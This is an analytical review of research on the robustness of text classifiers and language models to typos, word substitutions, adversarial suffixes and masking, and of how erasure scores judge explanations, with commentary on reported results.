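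Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got better results with a different mix of synthetic errors. They left 60% of the words intact and gave the rest, in equal shares, a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a substituted letter or a swapped pair of adjacent letters, generating new errors in every pass through the data. On German text with 39% of the words misspelled, this training raised the score from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss caused by the misspellings. It recovered about 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

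They then left out one kind of error at a time from training. Without deletions, the German score fell by 8.38 points, compared with 4.53 without insertions, 3.11 without substitutions and 0.27 without swaps. Deletions presumably helped because people often leave out letters. The combination also mattered, since training on substitutions alone slightly lowered the score on human errors, even though removing them from the mix did harm.

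Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success where Belinkov and Bisk had failed to the deletions and insertions. Their noise was also milder, which may have helped. Training with swaps alone raised their German score from 12.49 to 14.04, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's swaps lowered theirs from 14.02 to 13.37. Karpukhin and colleagues swapped letters in only 10% of the words, while Belinkov and Bisk altered every word of four or more letters and used one fixed damaged copy of the text. But the networks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the milder noise made the difference.

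The benefit depended on how many errors the text contained. When only 2.4% of the German words were misspelled, training on synthetic errors raised the score by 0.22 points, but it lowered the score on clean text by 0.67 points. It made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where the score rose by half a point in one translation direction and fell by half a point in the other. These posts contain slang, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which random edits rarely produce, and spelling mistakes are not especially common in them.

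Typos still reduce the performance of recent classifiers. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written Korean text built by fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. On essays, its performance fell to near chance once the typo rate passed 3%. A detector based on linguistic features lost accuracy more gradually and outperformed the XLM-RoBERTa detector at typo rates of about 4% and above.

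The detector may have treated typos as a sign of a human author, rather than simply failing to process misspelled words. The experiment added typos only to the machine-written texts, and the detector could have learned this association if the human essays in its training data contained more typos. The association would be reasonable for ordinary essays but easy to exploit. Training on typos in both classes should weaken it, but the detector would then lose an often useful clue.

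### From embeddings to words

Some adversarial training perturbs embeddings, but an attacker can change only the words. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on perturbed embeddings also protects a model against changes to words. They fine-tuned a small BERT model on film reviews in seven ways and attacked each version with four word-substitution methods.

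Of the seven methods, back-translation and SSMBA add altered texts before training begins, without searching for errors. SSMBA masks words and fills the gaps with a language model. A2T, its masked-model variant and BERT-Attack search for adversarial substitutes, and the last two take them from a masked language model. PGD-AT and LDS perturb embeddings in several small steps. PGD-AT trains the classifier to give the correct label after the perturbation, whereas LDS penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs before and after it.

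The table gives percentages. Attack success is averaged over the four attacks, and lower is better. The accuracy columns list the training dataset first, then the test dataset.

| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB → IMDB | IMDB → Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes → same | Rotten Tomatoes → Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 62.0 | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 |
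| SSMBA | 61.0 | 60.3 | 93.49 | 91.17 | 85.24 | 87.72 |
| Back-translation | 41.6 | 56.5 | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 56.1 | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 |
| Masked-model variant | 49.2 | 57.2 | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6 | 56.1 | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 |
| LDS | 71.4 | 61.5 | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 |
| PGD-AT | 66.2 | 60.5 | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 |

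Training on adversarial words made the attacks less successful on average but reduced accuracy in every column, by as much as 6.7 points on Yelp. PGD-AT raised accuracy in every column but gave almost no protection on Rotten Tomatoes and made the attacks more successful on IMDB. The other embedding method, LDS, was less reliable and lowered accuracy on Yelp by more than five points after training on Rotten Tomatoes.

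These averages hide large differences between attacks. On Rotten Tomatoes, PGD-AT reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%, a better result than A2T training achieved. But TextFooler's success rate rose from 82.1% to 87.8%, so testing only with A2T would have overstated the protection. Unlike TextFooler, A2T uses gradients to choose which words to change, and training on perturbed embeddings may have made gradients less useful for this without making the classifier much more robust.

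The perturbations had a maximum length of only 0.003, so, as with FreeLB, they may not have reached any synonyms.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on words gives better robustness than the other approaches. Their IMDB results don't fully support this, because back-translation gave more protection than any of the three word-based methods. Back-translation took 210 minutes on IMDB, compared with 1,600 for A2T, 158 for PGD-AT and 79 for ordinary training.

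Their results also conflict with those of Yoo and Qi, who found that A2T training protected substantially against both the A2T and TextFooler attacks on IMDB. In this comparison, the training reduced the A2T attack's success by only 8 points, and TextFooler's success rose by 6. The smaller BERT model may explain part of the difference. When results for the same method and dataset vary this much, one favourable test is weak evidence that protection transfers.

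Altinisik and colleagues also examined the models' neurons to learn why embedding training improved accuracy on new text. They retrained BERT to label parts of speech, such as adjectives and adverbs, because a word usually has a clear part of speech but may appear in both positive and negative reviews. For each part of speech, they found the five neurons most closely associated with it, then checked whether the words that activated those neurons most strongly were that part of speech.

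Across the eight parts of speech they list, this was true of 33 out of 71 words with ordinary training and 48 out of 73 with PGD-AT. They infer that embedding training improves generalisation because it produces more specialised neurons. But while the matches rose from 2 out of 15 to 6 out of 10 for adjectives, they fell from 5 out of 5 to none for past-tense verbs. They also tested a simple model that used only the ten highest-ranked neurons, which scored 34.2% with ordinary training, 35.3% with PGD-AT and 38.6% with LDS. LDS did best even though PGD-AT had the more specialised neurons and generalised better. The analysis also concerns a different task, so it can't establish why the sentiment classifiers improved.

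### Fine-tuning language models on damaged instructions

Large language models usually receive the task as a written instruction, which can contain errors. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned four models on about 123,000 instructions paired with suitable responses. They perturbed none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions, using six methods in equal proportion. One method removes function words such as "the" and "of". The others shuffle, delete, replace, insert or misspell words, each affecting about 25% of the words in an instruction. They did not alter the responses or the material accompanying the instructions.

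The table gives scores on test instructions that were all perturbed. MMLU is the closest of the tests to classification because its questions, which cover 57 subjects, are multiple-choice. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU, no fine-tuning | MMLU, intact training | MMLU, perturbed training | BBH, no fine-tuning | BBH, intact training | BBH, perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
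| Qwen-2.5 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

With perturbed training, two scores on intact MMLU questions stayed the same and two rose slightly. But the training hardly reduced the effect of the damage. Perturbing the instructions lowered Llama 70B's MMLU score by 6.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 5.8 points after perturbed training. For the other three models, the two drops differed by at most 0.3 points.

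Some of this remaining loss is unavoidable. In one example, deleting words turned a question about which sentence has the correct adjective order into "Which has the correct adjective". The fine-tuned model answered incorrectly, but the words left are not enough to tell what the question was.

On a third benchmark, GSM8K, the models scored much worse when a quarter of the instructions had errors than when all of them did. Llama 70B, for example, scored about 14% when a quarter had errors and 47% when all did. Adding errors should not raise scores this much, so these results may reflect a problem with the evaluation and are best set aside.

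Alajrami and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 8B on instructions with every word shuffled. The model did slightly better on most tests with intact instructions than it did after ordinary training. They suggest that it can often infer the task from the accompanying material. This is encouraging for accuracy, but the training rewards the model for answering scrambled instructions normally, which is the opposite of training a classifier to reject nonsense.

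They used the same six kinds of perturbation in training and testing, so their experiments don't show what happens with a new kind. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) test this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. Their models write Python programs from English descriptions rather than classify text, but the perturbations are similar. At character level, they introduced typos, swapped letters and changed capitals. At word level, they inserted or substituted synonyms and changed word endings. At sentence level, they used back-translation or changed the tense.

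The table shows the percentage of problems that StarCoderBase-1B, one of the smaller models, solved after fine-tuning on each kind of description.

| Test descriptions | No fine-tuning | Intact | Character | Word | Sentence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.3 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character | 2.3 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
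| Sentence | 3.4 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on intact descriptions. Training on word-level changes did worse than training on intact descriptions, even on word-level tests. Training on character-level changes carried over poorly to word and sentence changes. The mixed training did best overall on damaged text, but only by small margins. The test has 161 problems, so one percentage point is fewer than two problems.

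The choice of measure makes the benefit of perturbed training look larger. Liu and colleagues emphasise relative degradation, the fraction of the original score lost to the perturbation:

(score on intact text − score on perturbed text) / score on intact text

On word-level tests, the model trained on word-level changes had a lower relative degradation (3.5%) than the one trained on intact descriptions (13.6%), but it also solved fewer of the damaged problems. Its score fell less mainly because it started lower. Averaged over all six models in the study, relative degradation was 12.8% after intact training and 8.2% after perturbed training, but the share of damaged problems solved rose only from 26.3% to 26.8%.

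### Does size help?

Alajrami and colleagues report that their two large models benefited substantially from perturbed instructions, while the gains of the 7B and 8B models were inconsistent. This difference is less clear when the models are compared with ones given ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 70B improved consistently on perturbed MMLU questions, but Qwen 72B gained only 0.1 points, and the largest gain on perturbed BBH tasks was for a small model, Qwen 7B. It scored 50.6 when all its training instructions were intact and 54.8 when half were perturbed, which only returned it to about its score before any fine-tuning (54.9). With two models of each size, the results are better evidence of differences between individual models than of an effect of size.

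Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied model size more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging IMDB reviews, using the Pythia family (7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion). The attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of a text without changing the rest. The strongest attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens that make the classifier err but would give a reader no reason to change the label.

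Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were sometimes, but not reliably, more robust. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say whether the first of two words was longer.

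Model size had a clearer effect during adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. But each example required more computation in a larger model, and smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of computation. The larger models' protection also often carried over better to a new type of attack. All the attacks append tokens, so this does not show that the models would also resist typos or synonyms.

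The protection also depended on how much computation the attacker used. At the model sizes Howe and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, and they suggest that it could eventually disappear if the trend continues.

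## Does the training make a classifier use context?

A classifier can withstand typos, synonym swaps and added strings of tokens and still judge each text by a few cue words. Researchers have to test it on readable text to find out whether it uses context. If it does, its prediction should change when reordering the words or making a small edit changes the meaning, and it should stay accurate on texts whose cue words suggest the wrong label.

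A test of whether a classifier uses context needs ordinary texts as well as misleading ones. "The director thanked the critic" does not imply "The critic thanked the director", although the two sentences contain the same words. An inference model that predicts "entailment" whenever the words match gets this pair wrong. A model that never predicts "entailment" when the words match gets it right, but it also relies only on word overlap. Only pairs with matching words where "entailment" is correct would reveal that flaw.

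### Training on shuffled text alone

Ordinary training may not require a classifier to use word order. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa only on shuffled text and then evaluating it on intact text. On SST-2, the film-review dataset, it scored 91.97%, compared with 94.04% after ordinary training, a difference of 18 sentences out of 872. On MNLI, it scored about 85%, compared with 87.31% after ordinary training.

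The sentiment classifier was fine-tuned without any well-formed reviews, so fine-tuning can't have taught it how word order affects a review's label. The MNLI result is less striking if Gupta and colleagues shuffled only one text in each pair, as they did in their other experiments, because the model would still have trained on intact premises or hypotheses. RoBERTa had also learned a good deal about English word order in pretraining and may have used some of it on the intact test sentences.

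The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can do well on these datasets without learning from word order, but not that ordinary classifiers ignore it. The ordinary RoBERTa did change about a fifth of its MNLI answers when the words were out of order.

However, if the words alone are enough to classify nearly every training example, ordinary training does little to make a classifier learn how they combine. The loss is still high on the few examples where the words suggest the wrong label, but a model with 125 million parameters may be able to memorise those examples instead of learning the grammar that explains them. Standard accuracy would not show which it had done, because the test examples come from the same source and are just as easy to classify from the words alone.

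### A separate check for odd word order

Training a classifier to reject shuffled text does give it a reason to use word order. But it could learn to use word order only for spotting nonsense, and go on classifying valid text as before. Let *b*(label | *x*) be the output of a classifier that only adds up word scores, and let *d*(*x*) be the probability of "invalid" according to a separate check for odd word order. Together they form a classifier with an invalid class:

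*p*(invalid | *x*) = *d*(*x*)

*p*(label | *x*) = (1 − *d*(*x*)) × *b*(label | *x*)

If *d* is close to 1 for shuffled text and close to 0 for intact text, the combined classifier detects nearly all the nonsense but still gives "not good, but bad" and "not bad, but good" the same label. Entropy regularisation allows the same solution, except that the check produces an even split across the labels instead of "invalid".

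Some of Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier can learn to recognise disordered words without learning to check whether a text makes sense. A classifier trained to reject shuffled text caught 99.6% of alphabetically sorted texts, but only 32.9% of texts missing the less important half of their words. A classifier trained on texts with deleted words generalised better, catching 94.4% of shuffled texts.

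A better test is to run the classifier on readable text with misleading cues and ignore its score for "invalid". Dividing the remaining probabilities by 1 − *d*(*x*) makes them add up to 100% again and leaves exactly *b*(label | *x*). If the training only added a check for nonsense, the classifier should then do no better than an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy on the standard validation sets and the detection of nonsense, but neither shows whether the training did more than add this check.

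Al-Negheimish and colleagues came closer by testing their MNLI classifiers on HANS, a set of readable inference examples whose hypotheses contain only words from the premise. In the "subsequence" examples, the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise. For example, "The critic near the director laughed" contains "the director laughed" but does not imply it. In the "constituent" examples, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "the film failed" in "If the film failed, the studio closed".

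| HANS examples | Correct label | Ordinary training | Training with an invalid class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence | Entailment | 99.92% | 99.56% |
| Subsequence | Not entailment | 0.58% | 38.14% |
| Constituent | Entailment | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| Constituent | Not entailment | 2.66% | 11.48% |

The ordinary model predicted "entailment" almost every time. Training with the invalid class corrected more than a third of its errors on the subsequence examples and about a tenth on the constituent examples, while accuracy on the entailed pairs barely fell. This is evidence that the training does more than add a separate check, although the model still got most of the misleading pairs wrong.

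The strength of this evidence depends on the scoring. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailment", and Al-Negheimish and colleagues don't say how they counted "invalid". If they also counted it as "not entailment", some of the improvement could have come from a separate check that rejected misleading pairs. That check would have had to be selective, since the model hardly ever rejected entailed pairs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what changed inside the models.

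Another experiment by Al-Negheimish and colleagues points the other way. In SWAG, a model chooses which of four endings best continues a scene. During training, they added "is invalid" as a fifth choice for shuffled examples, but removed it for the test. With shuffled endings, accuracy fell to nearly chance. Shuffling the opening sentence had little effect, even though the training had included examples with shuffled openings. Once the model could no longer reject these examples, it chose an ending much as an ordinary model would. A model that never sees the opening sentence can answer 60% of the questions correctly, so the task itself gave the model little reason to use the opening.

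### Teaching word order first

A different approach is to teach the model about word order before it learns the task. *Out of Order* first measures how much ordinary classifiers use word order. As well as shuffling sentences, it swaps two nouns, which usually leaves the grammar intact. One question in the data asks how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and a passage supplies the answer. After the swap, the question became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and RoBERTa still judged that the passage answered it, with a confidence of 0.99.

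On this task, called QNLI, three BERT-type models kept 94.3% of their correct answers after a noun swap. An ideal classifier would also have kept some, because a passage that didn't answer the original question probably doesn't answer the altered one either. But half of the examples were answerable, so even if the models kept every "no", they must have kept at least 88.6% of their "yes" answers. The 97.8% they kept on film reviews is less worrying, since swapping two nouns often leaves the critic's opinion unchanged.

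RoBERTa seems to have solved QNLI largely by matching words. It has 144 attention heads, which relate the words of the input to one another, and 15 of them linked similar words in the question and the passage. On examples that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 75.5% when the researchers disabled these 15 heads, and to 97.0% when they disabled 15 random heads.

To make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order, the researchers first fine-tuned it to distinguish real sentences from copies with two random words swapped. It reached about 95% accuracy on new sentences. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on the actual task. The table shows how often the model kept a correct answer when they shuffled one sentence (50% is chance), and its accuracy on intact text. The right-hand column averages five runs for the models trained on word order first.

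| Task | Kept answer after shuffling | Accuracy on intact text |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 80.8% → 64.0% | 72.20% → 73.21% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 83.9% → 72.9% | 87.25% → 87.31% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.3% → 77.0% | 94.50% → 94.22% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 87.7% → 77.1% | 91.12% → 91.19% |
| QNLI (answerability) | 91.1% → 82.4% | 92.57% → 92.71% |

The models became much more sensitive to shuffling, but their accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain, on RTE, was about three of 277 examples, though *Out of Order* presents the gains as evidence that attention to word order helps. These results don't show that the training was useless, because even useful training would bring only small gains if the tasks rarely require word order.

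They also do not show that the models used word order to interpret valid sentences. A model that had learned to detect misplaced words might output "no" whenever it found them, which would also make it more sensitive to shuffling. Repeating the noun-swap test after the training would be more informative, because many of the sentences in that test are grammatical.

### Small edits that change the label

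Training data can also pair a readable text with a copy that someone has edited just enough to make a different label correct. This is called counterfactually augmented data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied this method to natural language inference, with separate edits to the premise and the hypothesis. The table gives their classifier's accuracy in percentages.

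| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

Including edited pairs in a training set of 8,300 pairs raised accuracy by 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 points on revised hypotheses, but lowered it by 4.3 points on original pairs. The classifier trained on this mixture was also more accurate on revised premises than one trained on 60 times as many original pairs, although the latter was more accurate on revised hypotheses.

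Revised premises are hard for an ordinary classifier because the hypothesis stays the same while the correct label changes. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis gives both versions the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. Ignoring the premise works well on ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network on hypotheses alone, and it reached 69% accuracy on the standard SNLI test. When they retrained it on the mixture of original and revised pairs, this shortcut became much less useful and accuracy fell to 44%.

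However, label-changing edits don't always force a classifier to consider how words combine. If an edit turns "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" into "A failure, relentless and ugly in its downbeat darkness", a classifier can get both reviews right by adding up a separate score for each word. It learns not to rely on "relentless" or "darkness", which occur under both labels, but it doesn't have to learn any grammar.

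A pair such as "not good, but bad" and "not bad, but good" does require more. A classifier that only adds up word scores gives both phrases the same probability *p* of being positive, so its combined loss is

−ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*)

If a classifier ignores word order, its loss can never fall below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, the value at *p* = 0.5. Only a classifier that uses word order can bring the loss close to zero. How much a classifier learns about context from a counterfactual dataset therefore depends on the edits in that dataset.

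The same dependence may explain why counterfactual data has had mixed success on text from other sources. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits lead to simplistic changes. They used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while reversing the sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, but it beat training on people's edits only in some settings. Freer rewrites expose a classifier to more ways of expressing an opinion, but they also change more words at once, which makes it harder to learn which change reversed the label.

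### When a classifier learns to ignore too much

Adversarial training on synonyms or perturbed embeddings teaches a classifier to keep its answer, which can work against its use of context. A simple case shows how. Suppose that a word with embedding *e* contributes *w* · *e* to the score for "positive", where *w* is a list of weights. A perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most

ε‖*w*‖

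The classifier can reduce this effect by making the weights smaller. But replacing "beautiful" with "ugly" changes the score by *w* · (*e*_ugly − *e*_beautiful), so smaller weights also make the classifier less responsive to a real reversal of meaning. It can avoid this by moving the two embeddings further apart. Similarly, Miyato and colleagues found that "bad" moved away from "good" during adversarial training. The training objective alone does not determine which of these a classifier will do, or how much.

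*CLINE* (2021) reports a case in which adversarial training apparently did harm. The test used IMDB reviews with small edits that reverse the label. An ordinary BERT correctly classified a negative review that begins by calling the Muppets a childhood favourite, but a BERT trained with FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings in several steps, classified it as positive. *CLINE* suggests that the FreeLB model treated the signs of negative sentiment as noise. That is plausible, but the researchers chose reviews that only the ordinary model got right, so these examples can't show how often FreeLB helps or harms.

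In experiments on inference and paraphrase detection, Chen and colleagues also found that standard adversarial training may make a classifier more likely to miss small edits that change the label. To address this, they added contrastive learning, which typically trains a model to give similar internal representations to texts that should be treated alike and different ones to texts that should not. This penalizes the classifier for responding to every edit in the same way.

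Tramèr and colleagues showed the same fault in certified models, though not in text classifiers. Their small changes to the inputs led people to choose a different label, but the models' predictions stayed the same, as their guarantees required.

### Training a model to notice changed questions

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) directly reduced excessive invariance in models that answer questions about a paragraph. They call this fault undersensitivity and look for it by replacing names in a question with other names of the same type. For example, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 98% to 99%.

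They use the same kind of beam search as Feng and colleagues. It succeeds when the model gives its original answer with a higher probability than before:

*P*(original answer | altered question) > *P*(original answer | original question)

This condition is strict, because a model that kept its answer but became slightly less confident would not count as undersensitive. The search still succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer in SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. Welbl and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful alterations and judged 84% to be well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none.

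To correct the fault, they added altered questions to the training data and labelled them "no answer". For data augmentation they chose the new names at random, whereas for adversarial training they searched for names that fooled the current model. In the table, "attack success" is the share of questions for which the search found an undersensitive answer, and F1 again measures overlap with the correct answer.

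| Training | Attack success | Attack success, new names | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Both methods also worked on names that had not been used to alter the training questions, so the models hadn't just memorised the replacements. Welbl and colleagues consider data augmentation the more effective defence, but it lowered scores on answerable questions by 4.9 points, compared with 0.7 for adversarial training. Adversarial training achieved about three quarters of augmentation's reduction in attack success. Some of augmentation's apparent advantage may come from models responding "no answer" more often.

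Another experiment largely rules out that explanation for the broader benefit. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on paragraphs that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model could answer correctly by finding the number and ignoring the rest of the question. They then tested it on paragraphs with several candidates, where this shortcut fails. All the original questions were answerable, so a tendency to respond "no answer" would have lowered the score.

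Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. A control model trained and tested on a reshuffled mixture of the data, without the shortcut, scored between 78 and 82. The altered questions closed about a quarter to a third of the gap to the control. They also raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on a separate test that adds misleading sentences to the paragraphs.

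These are the clearest gains on readable text with misleading cues, and they came from training the model to change its answer when the question changes. But they don't show that the model learned to use word order. Most replacement names probably don't occur in the passage, so a model could detect many altered questions by checking whether the names match. "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" would be a stricter test, because both names occur in the passage and the model could detect the change only from their order.

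## Why train on masked text before testing explanations?

Attributions should show which words a classifier relies on, but even a convincing attribution may be unfaithful. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real classifier's prediction, so researchers usually test attributions by erasure. They hide the words an attribution ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. But ordinary classifiers respond erratically to such damaged text. Masked fine-tuning, which trains the classifier on texts with randomly hidden words, is meant to make these responses meaningful.

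### Scoring an explanation by erasure

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives to its original prediction when it reads the text *x*, and let *r* be the words that an attribution ranks as important. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures for their benchmark *ERASER* (2020):

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because hiding the important words should lower the probability. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because the important words should support the prediction on their own.

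Both measures depend on how many words count as important. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) reduces this dependence by hiding the top word, then the top two, and so on up to *L* words:

AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σ [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without the top *k* words)], for *k* from 1 to *L*

The result is then averaged over all the texts. Fidelity instead records how many tokens have to be hidden before the predicted label changes. If the label of text *i* changes after *C*ᵢ of its *N*ᵢ tokens, then

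fidelity = 1 − average of (*C*ᵢ / *N*ᵢ)

A text contributes 0.85 if its label changes after 3 of its 20 tokens are masked, and zero if its label never changes, because it is then treated as if all its tokens had to be masked.

### A review that stays positive

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) shows how these measures can fail. A classifier trained on SST-2 classified the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive. Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as most important. Crothers and colleagues hid the words in order of importance, once by replacing them with the symbol for unknown words and once by deleting them. The table gives the probability of "positive" as a percentage.

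| Words still visible | Others replaced | Others deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| The images and solemn words | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| The and solemn words | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| The and words | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| and words | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| words | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Replacing the three top words lowered the probability to 71.7%, but replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. The label never changed, so this text contributes zero to fidelity, the worst possible score, even though the attribution had identified the three words whose removal reduced the probability most.

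The other measures are also hard to interpret here. Comprehensiveness is 0.274 for the top three words but 0.043 for the top five, although the top five include the same three. Deleting the top three instead of replacing them lowers the score to 0.111. AOPC is 0.079 with *L* = 3 and 0.082 with *L* = 5, which looks stable only because it averages a large drop with several small ones.

The last probability is the most suspicious. "Words" doesn't indicate whether a critic liked a film, and the two labels are about equally common in the SST-2 test data, so the classifier should have given a probability close to 50%. Its failure to do so was wrongly blamed on the attribution.

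### High scores for bad behaviour

Researchers have also used fidelity to compare classifiers, on the assumption that a model with higher scores is easier to interpret. Crothers and colleagues tested this assumption on BERT and RoBERTa, using the same attribution method for both. In one dataset, made up of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the two models classified intact comments about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but BERT's fidelity was 0.304 and RoBERTa's was 0.118.

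Most of the difference comes from comments whose label never changed, which made up 9% of the comments for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score of 88.2% counts each of these comments as 100%, although Crothers and colleagues interpret the score as the average share of a comment's tokens that must be masked before its label changes. For the other 14% of comments, the label must have changed after an average of only about 16% of the tokens were masked.

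BERT's prediction changed on 91% of the comments, typically after about two thirds of the tokens had been hidden. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, so unless the sample had a very different mix, BERT must have reclassified most of the harmless comments as toxic. RoBERTa got the lower score, but its predictions were more sensible, because hiding words in a polite comment almost never makes it toxic.

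A classifier can also get high fidelity by being oversensitive. In one example, BERT classified a report about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. Hiding the word "vote" changed the label to business news, and so did an adversarial attack that replaced "vote" with "election". The report was still about Venezuelan politics. A classifier that changes its label this easily gets a fidelity close to 1 on the text, although a robustness test would count the same behaviour as a fault.

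Crothers and colleagues conclude that erasure scores can help compare explanations of one model but should not be used to compare models. They suggest calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

### Unfamiliar input

The likely cause of these results is that masked text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any of the text used in fine-tuning. BERT-type models are pretrained on text with hidden words, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while erasure tests may hide any share up to 100%. The classifier may also lose some of its ability to handle the mask token during fine-tuning, when the token no longer appears.

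Crothers and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside the models. They averaged the outputs of the second-last layer over all the tokens of a text, which gave 768 numbers per text, and compared the averages for intact and masked texts. On all four datasets, the averages for masked texts moved further from those for intact texts as more tokens were hidden. The masked texts' averages also became more alike, presumably because the texts increasingly consisted of the same symbol.

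The effect of hiding tokens depended on the length of the text. The SST-2 samples averaged about 12 tokens, and hiding two moved their representations far from those of the intact texts in a two-dimensional map. The Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, so hiding two made little difference, but changing the predicted label usually required hiding many more. RoBERTa's representations of these comments moved less than BERT's, which may explain why its predictions changed less often.

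This evidence shows that the models represent masked text differently, but it doesn't show that this causes wrong answers. Even a good classifier should represent a text differently when most of its words are missing. Crothers and colleagues also replaced words with the unknown-word symbol, which models that split words into fragments rarely encounter, so the mask token might have caused smaller shifts.

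Hase, Xie and Bansal argue more generally in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* (2021) that training does not determine how a classifier responds to unfamiliar input, so chance factors such as its random starting weights can influence the response. People reading an explanation expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. If the explanation or its score depends on these chance factors, it doesn't reliably show them that. The argument is supported by an earlier finding, cited by Crothers and colleagues, that models that differ only in their starting weights can have very different fidelity scores.

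The argument also applies to leave-one-out, which computes its scores from texts with a word removed. As a remedy, Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed including texts with masked words in the training data.

### Retraining after removal

An older solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019. To test an attribution method on text, researchers hide the words it ranks highest throughout the dataset, train a new classifier on what remains, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls more than it does after hiding random words, the method found useful words. The new classifier is trained on masked text, so the masked test inputs resemble its training data.

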